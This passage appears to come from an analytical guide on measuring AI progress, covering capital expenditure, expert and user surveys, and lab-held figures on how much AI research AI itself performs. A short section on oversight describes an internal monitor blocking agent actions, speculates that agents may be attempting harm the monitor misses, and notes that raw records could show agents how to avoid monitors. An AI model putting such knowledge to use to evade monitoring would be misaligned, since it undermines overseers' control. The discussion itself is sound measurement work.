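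Capital expenditure needs a further correction, because large technology firms also buy warehouses, offices and ordinary servers. Bogaart and colleagues report that these firms' capital expenditure has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. If none of the earlier spending was on AI, and non-AI spending has not changed since, AI now accounts for three-quarters of the total, or about $117 billion of the $156 billion spent in early 2026. Both assumptions are doubtful, because some of the earlier spending was on AI and non-AI spending has presumably grown. The collector should publish the total alongside a range for AI's share.

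Total capital expenditure is also a poor proxy for how much compute the leading developers use. Its quadrupling in three years is growth of about 1.6 times a year, compared with 3 to 4 times for OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending. The two companies now spend about $90 billion a year combined, while Bogaart and colleagues project $770 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. If the companies' spending kept growing 3.5 times a year and capital expenditure 1.6 times, their spending would equal total capital expenditure in under three years. Rent and construction costs aren't directly comparable, but at least one of these growth rates will probably have to change before then.

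### Inflation and unfinished deals

*Nominal* dollars are the amounts people paid at the time. Comparing them across years exaggerates growth because prices rise. Our World in Data explains in its notes on AI investment that the ideal correction would use the prices of what AI companies buy, but no such index exists, so it uses US consumer prices instead. The adjusted series therefore shows how much the money could have bought in consumer goods and services, rather than how much AI hardware or research it paid for.

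Correcting for inflation makes little difference to a series that grows this fast. If prices rose 3% a year, the $433 million Anthropic spent in 2023 would be worth about $473 million in 2026 dollars, and its spending would have grown 85-fold instead of 92-fold. Inflation matters more for capital expenditure over ten or twenty years. To estimate how much computation the money bought, a forecaster should instead divide each year's nominal spending by the price of computation that year.

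Announced deals can change substantially before anyone pays. In autumn 2026, OpenAI hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Bloomberg then reported that OpenAI had raised an initial $11 billion, and CNBC put the round at $15 billion. The valuation fell to $1.25 trillion. Anyone who entered the first report in a database as a completed deal would have recorded at least twice what OpenAI had received.

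Other deals end up larger than planned. In a November filing, Anthropic planned a public offering of at most $64.4 billion, and the *Journal* later reported that it had raised $81 billion. It is unclear whether the $81 billion includes any of the $26 billion from business partners, so adding the two could double-count some of the money.

Construction plans are harder to check, because the company that announces a plan may not be the one financing it. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and Epoch AI later identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing connected with the project. But Anthropic's own debts were only $6.2 billion at the end of September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, so its partners presumably did most of the borrowing. A dataset of such deals needs separate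 columns for the amounts announced, signed and paid, the date of each, and the company that owes the money.

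## Surveys of experts, firms and users

Data collectors mostly rely on surveys to learn how many people and firms use AI, how often they use it, and when researchers expect it to match human workers. Company accounts show how much customers pay for AI, but don't cover these questions. Survey answers depend on who responds, the exact wording of the question, and when people answer it.

### Single surveys, repeated surveys and panels

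A survey run only once can compare groups, but it can't detect change. The first such survey about AI seems to be Donald Michie's 1972 poll of people at a London lecture series. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of them thought human-level AI was at least 50 years away. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers, and 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed by its definition, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). That is 23 people, so chance alone gives a range of about 14% to 30%. The survey had no earlier round, so it can't show whether the share is rising.

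In a repeated survey, new respondents answer the same question each time. The results can show that a group's average answer changed, but not who changed their answer. If 20% of people use AI daily in two successive rounds, they could be the same people, or half of them could have stopped while as many others started.

A *panel* asks the same people again, which distinguishes these cases. It can also detect smaller changes, because differences between people that stay the same cancel out. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two results and r is the correlation between people's first and second answers,

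standard error of the change = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

If each round surveys 2,000 people and about 10% use AI daily, the 90% margin of error on the change between rounds is 1.6 percentage points with new respondents, whose answers are uncorrelated between rounds (r = 0). It falls to 0.7 points with a panel of the same people if r is 0.8.

Panels lose members over time, and answering questions about AI every month may lead some members to try it. Small panels also give noisy results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of researchers who had also answered one in 2016. Their combined forecast for when there would be a 50% chance of AI that can do everything people can moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for this 14-year shift to be statistically significant.

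### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has the longest series on researchers' expectations. Its main question is about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which will exist when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates below are those by which researchers collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing, as reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

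| Date of survey | Where the researchers had published | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | The same two | 738 | 2059 |
| October 2023 | Five conferences and a journal, including those two | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | The same six | 1,580 | 2042 |

Other publications give 2062 for the first survey and 2060 for the second, so a collector should take all four dates from one source or recalculate them.

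This is a repeated survey, not a panel, and the largest drop came in the year AI Impacts widened its invitations from two venues to six. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the wider group gave similar answers on extinction risk. Checking the HLMI date in the same way would require recalculating the 2023 value for NeurIPS and ICML authors alone. The mix of respondents can matter a lot. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that in a survey from 2012–2013, the largest group of respondents had attended a conference on general AI and typically gave earlier dates than the others.

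The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, when AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed 472 replies (23%) because it had invited those people by mistake. The *FAQ* criticises a rival survey for apparently excluding 20% of completed responses. Removing people who were never eligible is more defensible than removing odd answers, but readers still need to see the rule for exclusion.

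A low response rate matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI wouldn't be more likely to take part. In 2023, respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave a median 5% risk of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that the result wasn't caused by too many worried researchers replying. A bias in the other direction may be growing, because the leading AI companies publish less at these venues, so their staff are probably underrepresented. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the 2042 date is too late.

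### The question about occupations

AI Impacts also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable. In 2024 the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than for HLMI. Taken literally, the two answers are inconsistent, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation.

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of its questions, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap between the "every task" and "every occupation" forecasts. According to the survey paper, the reason is unclear, though the different definitions and framing may contribute. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tests and software, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and judges.

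The date for occupations moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey, and the date for HLMI also moved earlier. The shared direction is better evidence than either date. A forecaster who enters 2042 into a model as the experts' view should also run the model with 2098.

### The cost of publishing late

AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. The respondents answered eight months before GPT-5 came out, and their answers appeared in the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If METR's time horizon doubled every four months, it grew about 38-fold over those 21 months.

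Until a new value was published in September 2026, the latest one available was from 2023. The new value was itself out of date by then. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two surveys. At that pace, it would have moved another seven or eight years earlier before publication, though two surveys are too few to establish a trend.

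The delay also affects the 2023 list's question about researchers' views on extinction risk, which depends on a survey run in 2025. AI Impacts has published no survey from that year, and the list doesn't specify whether a December 2024 survey would count.

The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the choice of statistic affects how much concern appears to have grown. People favour round numbers, so a median can jump when a few of them change their answers. Across the three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%. A collector should therefore store the whole distribution of answers.

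### The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with good track records. The topics change, so a particular question may not return for a long time. Metaculus lets anyone with an account enter a forecast and change it at any time.

The Metaculus dates below are from 26 July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's date is from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey that closed on 11 May.

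| Source | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panel members agree that AI outdoes a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes tests of conversation, reasoning and mathematics, and learns a video game | August 2028 |
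| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |

The first, second and fourth dates come from three groups answering three different questions, so joining them would misleadingly suggest that experts moved their AGI forecasts eight years later between December 2024 and May 2026, then 18 years earlier in under three months. Even the two Metaculus dates, which come from crowds of similar size, are four years apart.

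The institute's median date of 2050 is also conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which its median expert considers 80% likely. For a forecaster who holds both views, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The chance reaches 50% only at some later date, which can't be calculated from these two numbers.

Each source can still show change over time if its question stays the same. On Metaculus, forecasters can respond to a new model within hours, but some of the about 1,900 people who have forecast when the first general AI system will arrive may not have looked at the question for years. The institute knows who its respondents are and when they answered, which makes it easier to tell whether people changed their minds or different people replied.

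### Do expert forecasts measure progress?

Sceptics argue that these surveys measure opinion about AI, not AI itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* was one criticism of the 2023 survey. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting events decades away, and changing a question's wording can shift the forecast by half a century. Researchers also disagree widely, with the middle 90% of answers to the 2023 extinction question ranging from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

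AI Impacts concedes that such forecasts are rough guesses. It argues that policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and that the surveys disproved the claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.

A consistent series also records what informed people expected and when, so others can later compare those expectations with events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's, and download and fine-tune a language model. People can score those forecasts sooner than forecasts of dates in the 2040s.

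Revisions to survey forecasts can also show whether experts are slow to adjust to new evidence. Someone who already uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. The HLMI date has moved earlier in every survey since 2016, which suggests that researchers have been slow to adjust, though there have been only three revisions and the group of respondents changed. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert underestimated benchmark progress, which also suggests slow adjustment.

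The dates experts give in surveys measure their expectations, and the sceptics are right that they don't measure progress. Forecasters shouldn't count them as independent evidence alongside benchmark trends that the experts had already seen. The surveys become more useful as more of the forecasts come due and can be checked against what happened.

Language models aren't a good way to fill gaps between surveys. Kauk gave the AI Impacts extinction question to 241 of them, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%, so using models in place of researchers would record a consensus that doesn't exist among researchers. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources, which suggests the models were partly repeating published results.

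### How the Census Bureau changed its question

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best series on how many American firms use AI. It covers a sample of 1.2 million businesses in rotation and receives about 20,000 responses every two weeks. From September 2023 it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to ask about use "in any of its business functions", which includes tasks such as drafting emails.

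About 10% of firms said yes to the old question in late 2025, and about 18% said yes to the new one that November. Most of the increase from 10% to 22% by July 2026 is therefore a series break, and it doesn't show that AI use more than doubled in less than a year. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the share rose by 3.9 points in the whole year before the change. At that pace, real growth over a month or two would explain less than one of the eight points between the old and new questions.

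| Period | Question | Rise in points | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2025 | Old | 3.9 | 68% |
| November 2025 to July 2026 | New | about 4 | about 22%, or 35% a year |

AI use grew under both questions, but a forecaster can't tell whether growth sped up or slowed down. The percentage growth rate seems to have halved, while growth in percentage points rose from 3.9 to about 6 a year. The new question starts from a higher base because it includes firms with only casual uses, so the same number of new adopters produces a smaller percentage increase.

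Multiplying the old values by 1.8 to join the two series doesn't work well either. At the changeover, the share rose by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing. That multiplier would put professional services at about 41% and manufacturing at about 8%, while the new question gave about 33% and 12%. If the Bureau had given the old question to a random half of the firms for a few months, it could have measured the effect for each industry.

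The new wording arrived with a longer set of AI questions, which ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). Extra questions can remind people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten, so the first values under the new wording may not be fully comparable with later ones. A chart should show a gap at November 2025, as Poleg does on his site.

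The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and their answers have been fairly accurate. At the start of 2025, around 9% expected to, which matched actual use by the end of June. The following winter, 22% expected to use it within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and actual use reached that level in July.

### Share of firms or share of workers?

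Other surveys from the same period give much higher figures.

| Survey, late 2025 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 18% | Firms that use AI |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | 32% | Workers whose firm uses AI |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78% | Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 41% | Workers who say they use generative AI at work |

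About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, and large firms use AI more, so the share of workers at firms that use AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. Allen thinks that differences in sampling and weighting explain much of the gap between the first and third figures. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32%, which leaves 46 points unexplained. Executives may know about more uses than whoever fills in the Census form, or feel pressure to report some. Allen also suggests that people who are used to the old Census question may still leave out minor uses.

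### Polls of daily use

In March 2026 Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 2,021 US adults about AI. According to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), half had used an AI service in the past week, and 16% of those users had done so on six or seven days. These frequent users made up 8.2% of all adults, and the figure for August is 18.7%. The August figure probably comes from a poll of 1,747 adults that Ipsos (2026) carried out from 10 to 19 July and published on 6 August, in which case a collector should date it July.

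With samples of this size, chance can't explain a rise of more than ten points. But at that pace, practically every adult would be using AI nearly every day by April 2027, so the increase either won't last or partly reflects something else. The first thing to check is whether 18.7% is a share of users, like the 16% in March, in which case the rise would be less than three points.

Question wording can change the results by more than this apparent growth. Two weeks before the March poll, Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found 24% using chatbots at least once a day, three times Epoch's figure for use nearly every day. Pew's respondents described their general habit, while Epoch's reported how many days they had used AI in one week. People may overstate how often they usually use it, and they may skip a few days in an ordinary week.

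Trends within one poll are safer than comparisons between polls. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) puts the share of adults using AI daily in their personal lives at 14% in April 2025, 19% in August and 21% in November. Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* (2026) found that frequent use had been flat since November 2025, but its tracker covers only people who say they are familiar with AI tools. As less enthusiastic people join that group, the share of frequent users within it can stay flat even while the number of frequent users rises.

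Epoch AI started a monthly poll in October 2026, which should eventually be the best of these series. But its highest answer is now "5 or more days" (*Polling on AI usage*, 2026), so the near-daily series can't continue. The new answer still provides a rough check, because it includes everyone who used AI on six or seven days. If the October share were well below the summer figure of 18.7%, either the summer figure was too high or use had fallen.

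Small changes are hard to detect even when the question wording stays the same. In three surveys in March and April, Epoch AI (2026) found that 3.0%, 4.4% and 4.3% of adults had used Claude in the past week. It reported a significant upward trend: if use had not changed, the probability of a rise at least that steep would be 4.5%. But it tested every service in the survey, and only Claude showed a significant trend. If it tested ten services and use of none of them had changed, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one showed a significant trend.

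### Recorded use and company counts

People also misremember what they did. An earlier Epoch AI questionnaire asked how many messages respondents had sent to chatbots in the last seven days, but few people could know that number. Recorded chats avoid this problem. Epoch has a database drawn from the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 Americans on a panel run by the polling company YouGov, covering December 2022 to December 2025. The database follows the same people over time, so researchers can tell whether total use grows because more people start or because existing users send more messages.

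The histories don't include use of Claude or Gemini, so someone who switches to another service appears to have stopped using AI. People who agree to share their chats may also differ from those who refuse. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) warns that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. This should matter less for chats from before the study, although people can delete those. A collector could ask the same panel members how often they used ChatGPT last week and compare their answers with the records. The size of the error in their answers would help in interpreting polls that have no records to check against.

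Companies have the most complete records but choose what to publish. In mid-2025, OpenAI had over 700 million weekly users, who sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That is about 25 messages per user per week. The investor figures from autumn 2026 imply nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, a rise of about two-thirds in a little over a year.

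A company's user count can't confirm a national poll unless both cover the same people. In March 2026, 31% of US adults said they had used ChatGPT in the past week, but a worldwide total of users doesn't show how many are American or adult. It may also count someone with two accounts twice and a family that shares one account once. A weekly total doesn't distinguish someone who asks one question from someone who works with ChatGPT all day. OpenAI now offers usage data for download with a version number and a description of its methods (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI Signals v3.0*), but only OpenAI can check the underlying counts.

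## How much AI research is done by AI, and other figures only laboratories hold

AI companies also hold the only detailed records of how much of their own research AI does. Forecasters want these figures because forecasts usually extend past trends, and people did most of the research behind those trends. If better models speed up the development of the next ones, progress will be faster than such forecasts predict. Suppose a capability index has been rising 15 points a year and its pace doubles after one more year. Extending the old trend over two years gives a rise of 30 points, but the index will rise 45.

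Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains that training compute and time horizons are only indirect evidence, because neither shows how much of a researcher's job AI can do. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast research automation and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

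### What the published figures count

| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Google, new code | Code that AI generated and engineers accepted | Over 25% in October 2024 |
| Anthropic, merged code | Lines added to production software that Anthropic can trace to its model Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic, R&D Automation Index | Research and development work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
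| OpenAI, task success | Researchers' tasks that AI agents completed, among those with a clear outcome | Generally rose from January to July 2026 |
| OpenAI, agent labour | Hours that agents ran for each hour that people worked | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 |

Even the two code figures aren't comparable. When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, updated his figure to "well over 30%" in April 2025, he described it as code that involved people accepting AI suggestions. Under that description, a file in which an engineer accepted one suggestion and typed the rest might count in full. Anthropic counts lines. Its paper *When AI builds itself* adds that the company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's lower figure is conservative, because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include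 code that other software generated.

The R&D Automation Index, which covers more than code, rates work from level 0 (AI has no role) to level 5 (AI works autonomously). At level 4, "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that over 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area.

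About two-thirds of the work was at level 3, where AI does large parts under close direction. If much of that work is near the boundary with level 4, a slightly better model could move a large share of it to level 4 at once, and so could a slightly more generous rater. Anthropic used its own models as raters and acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI is a risk. Whenever it changes the rating model, it should have the new one also rate a sample of old tasks.

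The scale closely resembles the one in Epoch's proposal, which lists more than sixty research tasks in six groups, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Epoch rated each task itself and calls the ratings quite subjective. Combining such ratings into one percentage also requires weighting the tasks. OpenAI measured how many of its agents' output tokens fell into each of Epoch's six groups, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. But plans are short, so token counts would understate AI's role in planning even if AI did all of it. Weighting each task by the hours people spent on it in a fixed year, say 2024, would be better, and would also stop the index from rising just because agents produce more of the easy work.

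Success rates depend on what counts as success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly did the job without needing corrections. By that standard, the success rate on its most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A task that needed one correction could therefore count as a success at OpenAI and a failure at Anthropic. At both companies, AI judges success and employees choose which tasks to delegate. If employees learn to avoid the tasks that agents fail, the success rate will rise even if the model stays the same.

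### Why 80% of the code isn't a fivefold speed-up

If engineers write as much code as before and AI adds four lines for each of theirs, AI's share is 80%, but nobody has saved any time. Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% was still 1.6 times what the typical engineer merged per day in 2024.

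Even when AI does replace human coding, the other steps in a research project limit the gain. In this made-up example, AI writes 80% of the code:

| Step | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and designing the experiment | 20 | 20 |
| Writing code | 30 | 6 |
| Reviewing code | 5 | 9 |
| Waiting for the experiment to run | 25 | 25 |
| Analysing and discussing results | 20 | 20 |
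| Total | 100 | 80 |

The project takes 20% less time, a speed-up of 1.25 times. If writing and reviewing code took no time, the project would still take 65 hours, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. The steps that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole, which is known as *Amdahl's law*. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. AI also helps with the other steps, so the true gain may be larger than in the example, but we can't tell how much larger from the share of code.

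Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much faster researchers work from the eightfold rise in code, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his model. One reader pointed out that if each piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took half the time before AI, then even instant coding can only double the output of both. An eightfold rise would require coding to have taken at least seven-eighths of the time. More plausibly, much of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Those fixes have some value, but they don't mean that the next model will arrive four years sooner.

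### What outside checks have found

METR's randomised trial in early 2025 measured speed directly. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

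METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. Those who had taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. But 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed many of the cases where AI helps most. METR considered the results too unreliable to measure the speed-up and started to redesign the experiment. Randomised trials will get harder as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

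The first trial is good evidence against trusting people's impressions, but we can infer little from it about laboratories in late 2026, which have far better models. Neither trial covered the work of building frontier models.

Another check compares code with finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Some of the extra code may go into larger releases or future ones, but a forecaster who used coding activity as a proxy for finished products would have overestimated the gain several times over.

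Staff surveys give the highest figures. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their own gain at around 12 times on average. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's.

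METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case about the risks of automated research. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that research could accelerate greatly before AI can do all of it.

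### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's pace had roughly doubled. Infobae gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

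These findings are compatible, because METR compared Anthropic's pace with its own past, while Anthropic compared it with a present without AI. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of this number. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without that help would be 1.2. So

speed-up from AI = 2 / (2 − 0.8) ≈ 1.7

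With the same 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes about 1.2 to 2.1. The result would be somewhat higher if AI was already helping before October 2025. For example, if AI was already adding 10% to the old pace, the central estimate would be 1.8.

The gap between 1.7 and 2 may matter for policy as well as forecasts. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Such a threshold needs a stated baseline, because a company can be twice as fast as it was last year but less than twice as fast as it would be without AI.

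Collectors should also be careful about reading a trend into the earlier estimates of the acceleration. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more, and that for Haiku 5.5 at 1.7, compared with METR's 1.9 on the same kind of index. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it includes unreleased models, so at least that increase reflects better coverage rather than a faster pace.

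### Oversight and the use of compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes two more series, on how well people oversee AI agents and on how the company divides its compute. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A rate that low could mean agents rarely try anything harmful, or that the monitor misses most of their attempts. Evaluators could tell which by inserting actions that the monitor should block and counting how many it catches.

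Anthropic estimated that, during one week in July, safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and 12% of the compute used for research that AI carried out. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same figures as the share for safety monitoring, a much narrower category. A single week is too short to show a company's normal allocation.

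A compute series has to cover every model, as OpenAI's figures show. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons, and in the following week the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%. Anyone checking a slowdown agreement by looking only at the most advanced models would have thought that training had more than halved.

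### How outsiders could get comparable figures

Companies could agree on definitions voluntarily. Anthropic suggests that other developers publish similar measurements regularly, and OpenAI already uses Epoch's list of tasks. Companies would also need to use the same weights and the same rule for tasks in which a person intervened. To compare raters, they could have their models rate a shared set of work records, which people would also rate. If one company's model put 30% of the set at level 4 and another's put 20%, readers would know the two published indexes weren't on the same scale.

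Even when companies share common definitions, a company can apply them generously. An outside audit can check a single claim. For its review of Anthropic's February report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a version with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. With this access, METR could find that the argument was weak but could not produce a better number.

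Evaluators who work inside the company could produce one. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about the same access as its own risk-assessment teams have. They would report incidents and monitor measures such as the automation index. METR's investigation, which was separate from this plan, shows what such access can achieve.

It also shows what a company can withhold. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence missing, but readers have to trust its judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

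Laws can reach companies that won't volunteer. The main ones already require a good deal of disclosure:

| Law | What developers must disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the content used for training | The public |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, including parameters, training compute, training time and energy use | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
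| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks that a model meets the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk | The European Commission |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents with systemic-risk models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators | The public |
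| California's SB 53 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

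California and New York impose their most extensive duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have over $500 million in annual revenue.

None of the three laws requires a company to report what share of its research AI does or how much faster the research has become. The EU's documentation would fill many of the gaps in public estimates of training compute, but officials must keep it confidential. California's report on internal use comes closest, because a company that thinks automated research could cause a catastrophe would have to summarise its assessment. But the summary would cover whatever the company assessed rather than a standard measurement, and the public can't obtain it through a records request.

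Legislators could add a short table to that report, with the same definitions for every company. OpenAI says the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds its own successors. OpenAI's support makes a reporting requirement more realistic, though companies may still disagree about what goes in the table.

### Secrecy, cost and gaming

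Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals from METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. His argument is strong for the methods behind a speed-up, because publishing them could worsen the race that METR is worried about. It is much weaker for totals, because a rival who knows that AI leads 26% of the work still doesn't know how to achieve that, and Anthropic published that figure itself.

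Security is a better reason to restrict the raw records, which could reveal weaknesses in a company's systems or show agents how to avoid its monitors. Evaluators can read the records on the company's premises and take away only the totals.

An outside evaluator could check the figure by drawing tasks at random. If AI had led 26% of a sample of 400 tasks, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. At half an hour per task, the check would take 200 hours of skilled work, a small expense for a company that spends billions on compute. It might be a burden for small developers, but the laws' size thresholds would exempt most of them.

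Gaming is harder to prevent. A company preparing to sell shares may want to show investors a high level of automation, while one close to a threshold in its safety policy may prefer a low one. Either could change the figure by splitting tasks differently or supervising the work more or less closely. An evaluator can limit this by fixing the definitions in advance, choosing the sample, and comparing the index with measures that are harder to adjust, such as unreleased models' scores on a fixed set of tests. If the share of work that AI leads rose from 26% to 60% and those scores didn't improve any faster, it would mean that either the definition had loosened or the automated work wasn't what limited the pace of research.
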